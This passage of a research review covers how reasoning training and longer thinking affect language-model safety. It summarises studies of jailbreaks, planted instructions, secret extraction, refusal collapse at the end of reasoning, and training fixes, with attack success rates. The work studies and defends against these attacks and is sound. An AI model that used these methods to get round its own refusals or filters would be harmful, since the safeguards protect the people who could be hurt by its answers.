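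To measure how strongly the two abilities oppose each other in the Qwen2.5 models that had lost safety, Zhu and colleagues compared two directions in the models' internal activity. One separates correct from incorrect reasoning, and the other separates refusing from complying. In the middle and later layers, the cosine of the angle between them was negative but small, averaging about −0.13 (an angle of about 97 degrees), where −1 would mean exact opposites. By Young's formula in the previous section, a change that left reasoning unaffected could still achieve 99% of the largest possible gain in safety. Penalizing movement along the refusal direction during training brought harmful answers back to about their original level, with somewhat lower science scores.

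Zhu and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could still identify harmful requests from the fine-tuned models' activity with 98% accuracy, but could no longer predict whether the models would refuse. They conclude that the models recognise harm but fail to act on it. Another possibility is that the models now reason first and decide whether to refuse later, at a point the classifier did not cover.

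### A refusal that disappears at the end

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) examines when a reasoning model decides whether to refuse. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's internal activity, then applied it at every point in the reasoning. In several poorly protected models, including distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, the predicted chance of refusal rose as the model considered a harmful request and stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, a fixed sequence that marks the end of the reasoning, where it fell sharply.

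A small number of attention heads seem to cause much of the collapse. Yin, Leong and colleagues estimated how much each head pushed the model towards or away from refusing, then switched off the 3% that pushed hardest against refusal. Attack success fell below 10%. They note that switching off heads may harm other abilities, and that switching off too many can make the output incoherent. The classifier learned from the final position of finished texts, so its mid-reasoning scores may partly reflect talk about danger rather than a settled tendency to refuse.

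Learning to reason does not always cause the collapse. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Phi-4, which refuse more reliably, showed little or none of it. The researchers fine-tuned the weaker models on only the 700 examples with the largest collapse, chosen from a safety dataset of about 40,000.

| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 model | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, disguised requests | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
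|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before | 31.2% | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| 7 billion, after | 3.0% | 6.0% | 44.7% |
| 8 billion, before | 32.0% | 19.0% | 42.7% |
| 8 billion, after | 5.0% | 6.0% | 41.7% |

Attacks succeeded less often with both plain and disguised requests, while scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell by one point or less. Training on the full dataset reduced attack success a little further and lowered the test scores by 2.0 to 2.5 points.

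In this mechanism, the weak point is the step from the reasoning to the answer, and training for correct final answers in mathematics does not reward a model for protecting that step. The mechanism differs from reliance on non-robust features because nobody has altered the input to reverse a cue. The same fixed tokens end the reasoning whether a request is harmful or harmless. It also differs from the simplest kind of forgetting, since the model still has the internal signal that leads to refusal, and switching off a few heads restores that signal's effect.

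## Does longer thinking make a model easier or harder to attack?

A developer can make a reasoning model more accurate without retraining it, by letting it think longer. Varying the thinking time tests the trade-off more cleanly than the comparisons in the previous section, because the weights and training data stay the same. If the extra accuracy came from fragile cues, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, longer thinking would raise standard accuracy and lower robust accuracy. If longer thinking helps a model work out what a person wants, or which instruction it should obey, both standard and robust accuracy should rise.

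### When the rule is clear

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., January 2025) tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers did no adversarial training and varied only the inference compute. In the simplest tests, the prompt contained a mathematics problem, a block of text, and an instruction to ignore the block. The attacker could write anything in the block and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer, or multiply the right answer by 7. Each problem has one correct answer, so nobody had to judge whether a response was harmful.

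One attack filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a second language model that had up to 25 tries and learned from its failures. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any given strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the target model thought longer. The same happened when the attacker planted instructions in a web page that the model had to read. The hardest attack to resist optimised the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which ordinary users cannot do. Longer thinking helped against it in nearly every task, but a large enough attack still worked.

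In some tests, the attack's success rate rose with more thinking before it fell. With very little thinking, the model could not follow the attacker's instruction to multiply by 7, so the attack failed. With a little more thinking, it could follow the instruction, and it reliably ignored it only with much more. An experiment that compares no thinking with a little thinking could therefore find that thinking makes a model more vulnerable, even if the trend reverses with longer thinking.

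Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break the model at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between differed little. When the researchers reused attacks that had worked at other levels, 36% succeeded at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Unlike adversarial training, longer thinking generally makes these models better at ordinary tasks too. So on tasks with a clear rule, standard and robust accuracy rose together, and the o1 models had not reached a point where improving one meant reducing the other.

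### When the rule is unclear

Longer thinking did not help when the attacker could freely reword a harmful request. The attacking model succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking, often by removing the harmful purpose and asking for general information that could be used for good or harm. The judge compared the answer with the original request and counted it as a successful attack, even though answering the reworded question might not break any rule. In one such case, the target model described in general terms how people had plagiarised academic work.

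Some of these failures therefore result from how the responses were scored. Others resemble the earlier question about bank encryption, where the model cannot work out the asker's purpose however long it thinks. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but still needs somebody to write the law. Longer thinking helps a model apply a rule to unfamiliar inputs, but the model must already know a rule that covers the case and be able to tell instructions from data.

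On 60 requests that unambiguously broke OpenAI's policies, combined with 35 known jailbreaks, robustness rose almost steadily with thinking, even when the score counted only the worst tenth of the answers to each request. Thinking can also help a model notice harm that is spread across a text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful goals into fragments and scattered them through long texts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. At low effort, it usually put the fragments together but failed to recognise the result as harmful.

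### When the reasoning is visible

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning directly, between 100 and 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they cut it off and asked for the answer. If it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. They then checked either the final answer or the reasoning for signs that the attack had worked.

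| Attack | Model | Text checked | Resisted at 100 tokens | Resisted at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | QwQ-32B | Final answer | about 35% | about 75% |
| Extracting a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B | Final answer | about 60% | about 80% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | Final answer | about 70% | about 70% |
| Planted instructions | R1-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | about 90% | below 20% |

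The first two gains depended on clear rules in the prompts, which told the models to ignore other instructions or to protect the secret. For harmful requests, longer thinking made little difference. Turning thinking on raised the unsafe rate of Qwen3 models in the tests described earlier, but here even the shortest setting included some thinking.

The trend reversed in the reasoning itself for all three attacks. R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to extraction fell by roughly 60 points, and resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. If a model considers a planted instruction but ignores it in the answer, the attacker usually gains nothing. But a password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the answer omits it, and dangerous instructions are as usable in the reasoning as in the answer.

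Hiding the reasoning does not remove the problem if the model can act while it thinks. Wu, Xiang and colleagues let models write calls to outside software in their reasoning and counted the unsafe calls. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attack with 100 tokens of thinking, but only about 87% of them with 8,000. The calls were simulated, so this is weak evidence about real agents. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

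### Does each extra step add a chance to fail?

For visible reasoning, part of this result is true by definition. A text of 2,000 tokens contains its own first 1,000 tokens, so the chance that a secret appears somewhere in it cannot fall as the text grows. How fast the chance rises depends on the risk at each step. If every step independently has a 0.1% risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in $L$ steps is

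$$1-(1-0.001)^L.$$

This is 9.5% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. Wu, Xiang and colleagues give a version that does not require independence. If the risk at each step is at least $p$, whatever the model has written so far, the chance of a leak is at least $1-(1-p)^L$. This assumption is also strong, because the risk must stay at or above $p$ for every prompt and at every point in the reasoning.

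In practice, failures are likely to cluster in certain prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten has a 1% risk of a leak at each step and the other nine have none. The average risk at the first step is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 steps only about 10% of the prompts will have led to a leak.

The same calculation appears in an older argument that language models cannot write long texts without error. If 1% of tokens were wrong, only 37% of 100-token texts would have no errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) counters that most of the risk lies in a few key tokens and that models routinely correct themselves. The late collapse in refusal that Yin, Leong and colleagues found is an example of concentrated risk, because it happens at the end of the reasoning and a longer chain does not add more points where it can occur.

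Self-correction matters most when only the final answer counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability 0.1% at each step, and a model on the wrong track recovers with probability 1%. If an attack fools the model at the start, the chance that it is wrong falls from 100% to 39% after 100 steps and to 9% after 1,000. If the model starts on the right track, the chance that it is wrong rises from zero to 6% after 100 steps and to 9% after 1,000. In both cases, the chance stays at about 9% with further thinking.

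Longer thinking can help or hurt the same model, depending on whether the attack works at first. The model cannot recover from a leak, because it cannot take back a password that somebody has read. With the recovery rate set to zero, the chance of failure after 1,000 steps is again 63%.

### Do robust models gain more from thinking?

Longer thinking helped o1 less with altered images than with text. On a set of images that researchers had altered to fool Google's chatbot Bard, the attack success rate against a version of o1 that accepts images fell only from 46% to 39%, even with the most thinking tested. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* proposes that inference compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model that can't make sense of an altered image gains little from reasoning about it longer. If this is right, models already made robust by adversarial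 training should gain the most.

The first test used three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had a light form of it in the part that processes images, and one had it throughout training. The attacker altered a picture in small steps until the model gave a wrong answer the attacker had chosen about an object's shape, colour or texture. As a defence, the researchers added a correct description to the prompt and instructed the model to trust it over the picture. They repeated the description up to five times to increase inference compute. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed.

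| Adversarial training | Limit 16/255, no description | Limit 16/255, five repeats | Limit 64/255, no description | Limit 64/255, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Throughout | attack failed | attack failed | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At the larger limit, the description helped the most robust model far more than it helped the others. The lightly trained model gained more at the smaller limit, which keeps the pictures closer to those it saw in training. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they come from tests of a longer prompt rather than longer thinking.

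A second test compared immediate answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning, on 200 of the images made to fool Bard. Reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for the version without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the most robust one. Only the last two gains are statistically significant at the paper's strict 1% threshold. The first gain ($p=0.042$) would pass the usual 5% threshold, and the largest gain exceeds the smallest by nine images, so this test alone is weak evidence that robust models gain more.

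Larger models did not gain more. Without adversarial training, a model with 90 billion parameters improved by only half a point on the altered images, and one with 72 billion improved by five points. The researchers also tested InternVL 3.5, which its developers had trained with reinforcement learning to reason. Thousands of tokens of thinking improved its robustness substantially only after the researchers had adversarially trained its image encoder. Shown an altered picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the adversarially trained version mentioned the snout 28 times and recognised the insect. The original version mentioned the snout four times, wrote that it was absent, and misidentified the insect.

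Adversarial training causes the robustness-accuracy trade-off here. With reasoning, the LLaVA version without adversarial training scored 82.0% on unaltered images, while the most robust version scored 72.5%. Reasoning, however, raised accuracy on both unaltered and altered images for all three versions.

### A wider gap is not always a lower score

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, reached a much gloomier conclusion in September 2026. They gave Qwen3 models competition mathematics problems from AIME 2024, first unchanged and then wrapped in a story about a child asking a grandparent for homework help. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

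| Limit on thinking | Unchanged problems | Problems in a story | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.83% | 14.16% | 6.67 |
| 2,048 tokens | 24.58% | 15.42% | 9.16 |
| 4,096 tokens | 31.67% | 19.16% | 12.51 |

The drop from standard accuracy to robust accuracy (accuracy on the altered problems) almost doubled, which the paper calls "alignment collapse". This happened because standard accuracy rose more than robust accuracy did. Robust accuracy still rose, from 14.16% to 19.16%, whereas the theorem requires it to fall.

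The accuracy of a model that solves more problems has further to drop, so Wu, Xiong and colleagues also divided the drop by the accuracy on unchanged problems. This relative drop still grew, from 32% to 40% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 9% to 33% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Thinking therefore helped less when the problem came with distractions. On a separate logic test with an irrelevant sentence added, the larger model's accuracy did fall from 79.6% to 73.3% as the thinking limit rose from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, but it was still higher than the 55.2% the model scored without thinking.

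Other models lost much less. With an irrelevant sentence added, Claude Haiku 4.5's drop on AIME grew from 1.67 to 3.33 points, and GLM-4.6's drop on the logic test grew from 0.1 to 0.3. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so small differences there mean little. The tests also had no real adversary, because nobody searched for the changes that would most confuse the model. Since the problems were mathematical, "alignment" here means little more than staying on task.

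The paper's results on refusal are more worrying. The same models received 520 harmful requests, both plain and in three disguises. The table shows the share each model refused.

| Disguise | Qwen3-8B, no thinking | Qwen3-8B, thinking | GLM-4.6, no thinking | GLM-4.6, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Flipped text | 92.3% | 57.4% | 95.2% | 70.6% |
| Persuasion | 85.6% | 73.1% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
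| Words drawn with characters | 46.4% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 39.6% |

Robustness did fall here. The models still refused undisguised harmful requests but became worse at refusing disguised ones, as a trade-off between standard and robust accuracy would predict. A trade-off would also require thinking to make the models better at judging ordinary requests, for example by refusing fewer harmless ones, but the paper did not test this.

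Part of the fall may have the same cause as the early rise in Zaremba and colleagues' tests. A model has to decode a flipped request before it can comply, and thinking helps it do so. This cannot explain the losses under persuasion, which needs no decoding. The refusal tests also used only one thinking limit (4,096 tokens), so they cannot show whether longer thinking would reverse the trend.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues blame "attention dilution". When a language model writes a token, it divides a fixed amount of attention among all the earlier tokens. If it divided attention equally, a 200-token prompt would receive less than 5% of it after 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Real models divide it unequally, but the prompt's measured share still shrank as the reasoning grew. When the researchers repeated the original request after the reasoning, just before the answer, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate for flipped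 text rose from 57.4% to 64.6%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Either dilution is a minor cause or repeating the request only partly reverses it. Repetition also raised accuracy on the mathematics problems in a story by about three points, so in these tests the same change made the model both safer and better at reasoning.

### Thinking inside a safety filter

Developers also use language models as filters that label other texts safe or unsafe. A filter that flags many harmless messages is of little use in a large service, so its operator may set the threshold so that it flags at most 1% of harmless messages. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues measured the share of harmful texts that filters catch at that threshold in *Reasoning's Razor* (2026). For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for this task, thinking raised overall accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but reduced the share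 of harmful texts caught at the 1% threshold from 40.0% to 13.8%.

The cause is overconfidence. For example, the filter first gave a request for a short video script about making money with AI tools a 9% chance of being unsafe. As it reasoned about scams and vulnerable viewers, it raised that estimate to 99%. When harmless texts score as high as the most dangerous ones, a threshold high enough to allow the harmless texts also allows most of the harmful ones.

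Much of the damage in this example seems to come from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model caught almost as many harmful texts with thinking (29.5%) as without (31.8%), and thinking lowered its overall accuracy from 80.0% to 77.7%. Fine-tuning then made the model worse at the strict threshold with thinking and better without it.

Some remedies need no retraining. Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to call a text unsafe only if it was at least 90% certain, and the share of unsafe texts it caught on one dataset rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. They also report averaging the model's scores with and without thinking, but on a different task, detecting answers that a source document does not support. The model caught 39.2% of these answers with thinking, 51.8% without and 58.0% with the average. The problem these remedies address is badly calibrated confidence, which arises even without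 an adversary.

Thinking does not always improve ordinary filtering either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that every model it tested detected attacks better without thinking, on a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. However, thinking was set low, at 1,024 tokens for some models and "low" effort for others.

### Why models respond differently

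Safety training is another likely reason why longer thinking makes some models more robust and others less. Longer thinking made o1 more robust, while turning thinking on made Qwen3-8B less robust. Clear rules and hidden reasoning do not explain this difference, because both models faced known jailbreaks and the researchers scored only the final answers. However, o1 learned to reason about a written safety policy, so longer thinking gives it more time to apply that policy. A model that has seldom practised such reasoning may spend the extra time working out how to do what the prompt asks. This explanation would fit the hypothesis of *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, but nobody has yet tested it by giving two otherwise identical models different safety training and varying how long they think.

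The effect of longer thinking varies even among one developer's models. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.45% of plain harmful requests in its standard mode and 99.06% with extended thinking, a difference within the margins of error. Extended thinking seems to make models more vulnerable to instructions planted in material they read. HackerNoon reports that in some of Anthropic's tests, such attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.6 in 21.7% of cases with extended thinking and 14.8% without. For Claude Opus 4.8 working in a browser with its safeguards on, VentureBeat reports success rates of 0.5% with thinking and zero without. The safeguards had a much larger effect than the thinking mode, since without them attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time with thinking on.

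## Can the safety loss be avoided by training differently?

Safeguards can protect a finished model, but if the training recipe causes the loss of safety, developers should be able to prevent it during training. The clearest evidence for this comes from comparing two recipes that have similar costs and reach the same reasoning accuracy.

One training run that preserves safety shows that the loss was avoidable at that level of reasoning. Repeated failures are weaker evidence, because they could mean either that the task makes some loss unavoidable or that nobody has found the right method yet.

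### Drift from a safe starting point

The main alternative to the robustness theory is that models lose safety because training moves them away from a safe starting point. If so, any training that changes a model's responses enough can erode its refusals, whether or not it teaches reasoning, and training that keeps the model close to where it started should preserve them. Kini and colleagues suggested something similar when they measured how far reasoning models diverge from chat models.

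Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out a mathematical version for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]-\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

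For a given prompt, they assume that the model follows one of a finite number of paths $r$. Each path has a probability $g(r)$ of ending in a correct answer and a probability $s(r)$ of being safe. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each path by a weight $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Successful paths become more common, and the average safety changes by at most

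$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

with both quantities calculated for the starting model. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change at all. (The change in fact equals this expression, and the sign of the covariance gives its direction.)

Suppose a starting model refuses a dangerous chemistry question 80% of the time and answers it correctly 20% of the time, and the program rewards only the correct answer. With $\beta=1$, the weight on answering is about 2.7, and refusals fall from 80% to about 60%. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight is about 22,000, and refusals fall to nearly zero. If neither response earned a reward, refusals would stay at 80%.

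Independence is easy to satisfy for harmful requests, because mathematics training contains none and so never rewards answering one. But this also means the theorem is of little use for harmful requests, which are the case that matters. It derives the best response to each prompt separately, as if training on algebra could not affect how the model handles a request for stolen card details. Real models use the same weights for both, so a habit that earns rewards in algebra, such as always ending with a definite answer, can carry over to requests the model should refuse.

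Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) give a formula for the most capability a model can lose from training on safety data. It has the same gap, because it counts only prompts that occur in both datasets. Yet s1.1-32B became much less safe after training on worked solutions. Training on one kind of prompt evidently changes a model's responses to other kinds, and neither formula describes how this happens.

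Cho and colleagues also prove a bound for cases where independence fails, but it is loose. If half of the starting model's responses to a prompt succeed and training keeps only those, the bound allows safety to change by 100 percentage points. They also used a very light penalty in their training runs, with $\beta$ at 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one. At those values, the penalty would barely affect the theoretical optimum. If safety survived, a more likely reason than the penalty is that they stopped training early, or that the models learned from their own responses and so were less likely to drift.

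### Reinforcement learning on five benchmarks

Cho and colleagues compared six models trained by reinforcement learning, and two fine-tuned on reasoning traces, with the models they started from. The five benchmarks contain 1,418 prompts about hate speech, controversial topics, physical danger and other harms. On average, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after fine-tuning. These are the rates on BeaverTails, by far the largest of the five:

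| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (two versions) | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
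| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The average fall in harmfulness comes from the two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which were already fairly unsafe before the training. The other four models all became somewhat less safe on this benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter model's harmfulness rose by nearly four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The claim that reinforcement learning leaves safety unchanged is therefore too strong.

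Reinforcement learning did much less damage to safety than fine-tuning from the same starting model. But the comparison does not hold reasoning constant. Cho and colleagues report that reinforcement learning maintained or modestly improved reasoning, whereas the fine-tuning that produced s1.1-32B improved it by 22.6 points in Huang and colleagues' tests. Models trained with reinforcement learning may have kept more of their refusals partly because they learned less.

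### Safety data in the model's own words

If drift is the problem, safety training should do less damage when the examples resemble what the model would have written itself. Most safety datasets for reasoning models contain text by another model. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, the model to be trained first rewrites each example in its own words. If the new version is too long, or comments on the task instead of doing it, the original stays in the dataset. The idea resembles robust self-training for images, where labels from an ordinary network help preserve accuracy.

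The table shows the results for Huang and colleagues' direct refusals. Average safety is the share of safe responses on three benchmarks, including WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests.

| Model | Safety data | Reasoning accuracy | Average safety | Safety on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | None | 57.8% | 38.3% | 48.8% |
| s1.1-7B | Original | 18.5% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
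| s1.1-7B | Rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| s1.1-32B | None | 68.4% | 27.6% | 40.0% |
| s1.1-32B | Original | 47.0% | 97.0% | 91.6% |
| s1.1-32B | Rewritten | 60.1% | 93.9% | 82.0% |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy in the smaller model and three fifths in the larger one. Another test used 600 examples and varied only the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all of them rewritten, so the wording caused much of the safety tax here. However, both models were worse at resisting disguised requests after training on the rewritten data than after training on the original data. With STAR-1, a different safety dataset, rewriting recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost.

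The remaining loss of reasoning disappeared when the researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained only small matrices added to them, a method called QLoRA. With rewritten data, s1.1-7B then reached 59.2% on reasoning, 98.7% on average safety and 97.2% on WildJailbreak. The matching run with the original data is puzzling because its safety scores were identical to those of the untrained model, as if training had no effect. But the run with rewritten data shows that this model could become much safer without reasoning worse.

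Training a model to refuse again also takes little data. Ten of the original direct refusals raised average safety from 38.3% to 89.3%. Similarly, 50 examples were enough to fix self-jailbreaking, and 30 prompts were enough to repair VibeThinker-3B. The model probably still had most of what it needed to refuse. But the ten examples also made it refuse about half of the XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, and using all 1,000 was no better.

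### Hesitation in the safety data

The content of safety examples matters as well as their style. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses that DeepSeek-R1 had given to jailbreaks, plus 100 answers to harmless questions. They then attacked the models with PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request based on the target's replies. The attacks still succeeded 63.0% of the time on average.

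The main cause of the safety loss was a pattern called "weak vacillation", in which the reasoning rejects the harmful request but is undecided about something that seems innocent, such as whether to play the character the jailbreak describes. Safety filters let these examples through because nothing in them is harmful. Removing every other risky pattern from a small training set did not lower the attack success rate. Removing weak vacillation as well lowered it from 45% to 21%.

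They then told DeepSeek-R1 to refuse at once, without looking for other ways to fulfil the request, and trained the models on its new responses. PAIR's average success rate fell to 13.0%. Two simpler datasets, with brief reasoning or a fixed checklist of harms, worked about as well. These are the results for two of the models:

| Model | Safety data | Reasoning accuracy | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, PAIR | Over-refusal |
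|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion | None | 73.5% | 36% | 64% | 2.0% |
| | Improved long reasoning | 73.4% | 0% | 8% | 7.3% |
| | Brief reasoning | 75.3% | 0% | 4% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 80.0% | 4% | 92% | 2.7% |
| | Improved long reasoning | 76.6% | 0% | 18% | 10.7% |
| | Brief reasoning | 77.0% | 0% | 28% | 6.0% |
| | Checklist | 79.0% | 0% | 8% | 14.7% |

With brief reasoning, the distilled model resisted nearly all the attacks and reasoned as well as before. It refused only one more of the 150 harmless prompts. This is among the clearest evidence that a large weakness can disappear with almost no loss of usefulness, although the attacks covered only 50 harmful questions.

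The checklist had worse side effects on Qwen3-14B. It lowered the model's reasoning accuracy by only a point but made it refuse 14.7% of harmless prompts. The refusal rate may be higher on other harmless prompts, because the test prompts came from the same collection as the 100 harmless prompts used in training.

Training the distilled model on fixed refusals with no reasoning lowered its reasoning accuracy to 54.4%, and PAIR jailbreak attacks still succeeded 38% of the time.

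### Rewards for safe reasoning

OpenAI built safety into the training of reasoning models early on. In 2024 it introduced deliberative alignment, the policy-based procedure that Yuan and colleagues describe, which was used to train o1 and o3. Open research still uses the idea. STAR-1, for example, consists of safety reasoning based on written policies.

Many open models learn through group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, point out a weakness of this method for safety. If all the responses are unsafe, they all receive the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. When each response has a probability $p$ of being safe, a group of $G$ contains both kinds with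 probability

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

For eight responses, this is 99% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 8% when $p$ is 0.01. The model therefore learns least from the requests it handles worst. Developers often add a reward for variety, which can worsen the problem by encouraging the model to find more ways of complying.

The method, Beacon, also trains the model to imitate a safe response to each harmful request, so it has something to learn from even when all its own attempts fail. For harmless requests, the reward considers usefulness and honesty. Beacon penalises drift from the starting model only on harmless requests, so the model is free to change its behaviour on harmful ones.

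Beacon reduced the average safety error of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters by 15.56 to 30.42 points, and their reasoning accuracy stayed the same or rose. The safety error is the average of the harmful response rates on three benchmarks and the over-refusal rate on a fourth. The table shows two models from the main comparison.

| Model | Safety training | Average safety error | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
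|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.6% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| | Plain GRPO | 15.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| | Beacon | 1.9% | 1.2% | 80.6% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | None | 39.1% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| | Plain GRPO | 16.1% | 25.6% | 63.3% |
| | Beacon | 6.3% | 0.4% | 67.9% |

Plain GRPO made the distilled model safer, but the model also reasoned worse and refused a quarter of harmless prompts. Beacon avoided both problems, so they came from the training recipe rather than an unavoidable trade-off. The model trained with Beacon still gave harmful responses to 20.9% of the prompts in HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks.

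The gain in Qwen3-8B's reasoning deserves less weight. Its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 50.7% to 61.3%, but its score in competition mathematics hardly changed. Training on direct refusals also raised the science score, to 59.4%, so both gains may reflect how the model presents its answers more than how well it reasons.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses four separate safety rewards, for recognising harm in the reasoning, keeping harmful content out of the whole response, giving an answer that agrees with the reasoning, and adding useful advice to a refusal. The average safety score of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while its average on general tasks fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Its score on one coding benchmark fell further, from 39.8% to 33.7%. For the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, the score for the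 safety of its reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

Over-refusal was a much larger problem. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 47.7% of harmless prompts, up from 4.7%. When Sun and colleagues added harmless examples with their own rewards, over-refusal fell to 22.3%, and safety on two benchmarks fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The high safety scores in their main comparison match those of the version trained without these examples, which refused nearly half of the harmless prompts in these tests.

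### Restricting the updates

A more direct approach is to remove the part of each update that causes the damage. In SAVeR², let $g_s$ be the change in the weights that improves safety fastest and $g_r$ the one that improves reasoning fastest. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, training replaces $g_s$ with

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\langle g_s,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

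For example, suppose that reasoning improves towards the east and the safety update moves three steps west and four north. The correction removes the three steps west and keeps the four north, leaving an update 80% as long as the original. If this update is small enough, it does not affect reasoning. Larger updates can still do reasoning some harm because the direction that improves it changes along the way.

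With this correction, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was modestly higher (93.1%, versus 90.6% without it), as was its coding score (33.7% versus 32.5%). *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* applies a stricter rule to ordinary chat models. It removes any part of a safety update that would affect a chosen set of general abilities, even if the effect would be helpful. For Qwen2.5-7B, this increased the average gain across tests of safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness from 34.0% to 42.7%.

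Zhu and colleagues protected safety while a model learned to reason by penalizing movement along the refusal direction. The penalty grows with the square of the distance moved. In Qwen2.5-3B, applying it to seven layers failed because the movement continued in later layers, so they had to extend the penalty to 14 layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, applying it to five layers was enough to reduce harmful answers from 25.3% to 11.3%.

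The larger model became safer by using extended thinking less often, so its result is weaker evidence that a model can keep both its new reasoning and its old refusals. Its science score was also 4.4 points lower than without the penalty, although a difference of 20 questions out of 448 could be due to chance.

### Costs that remain

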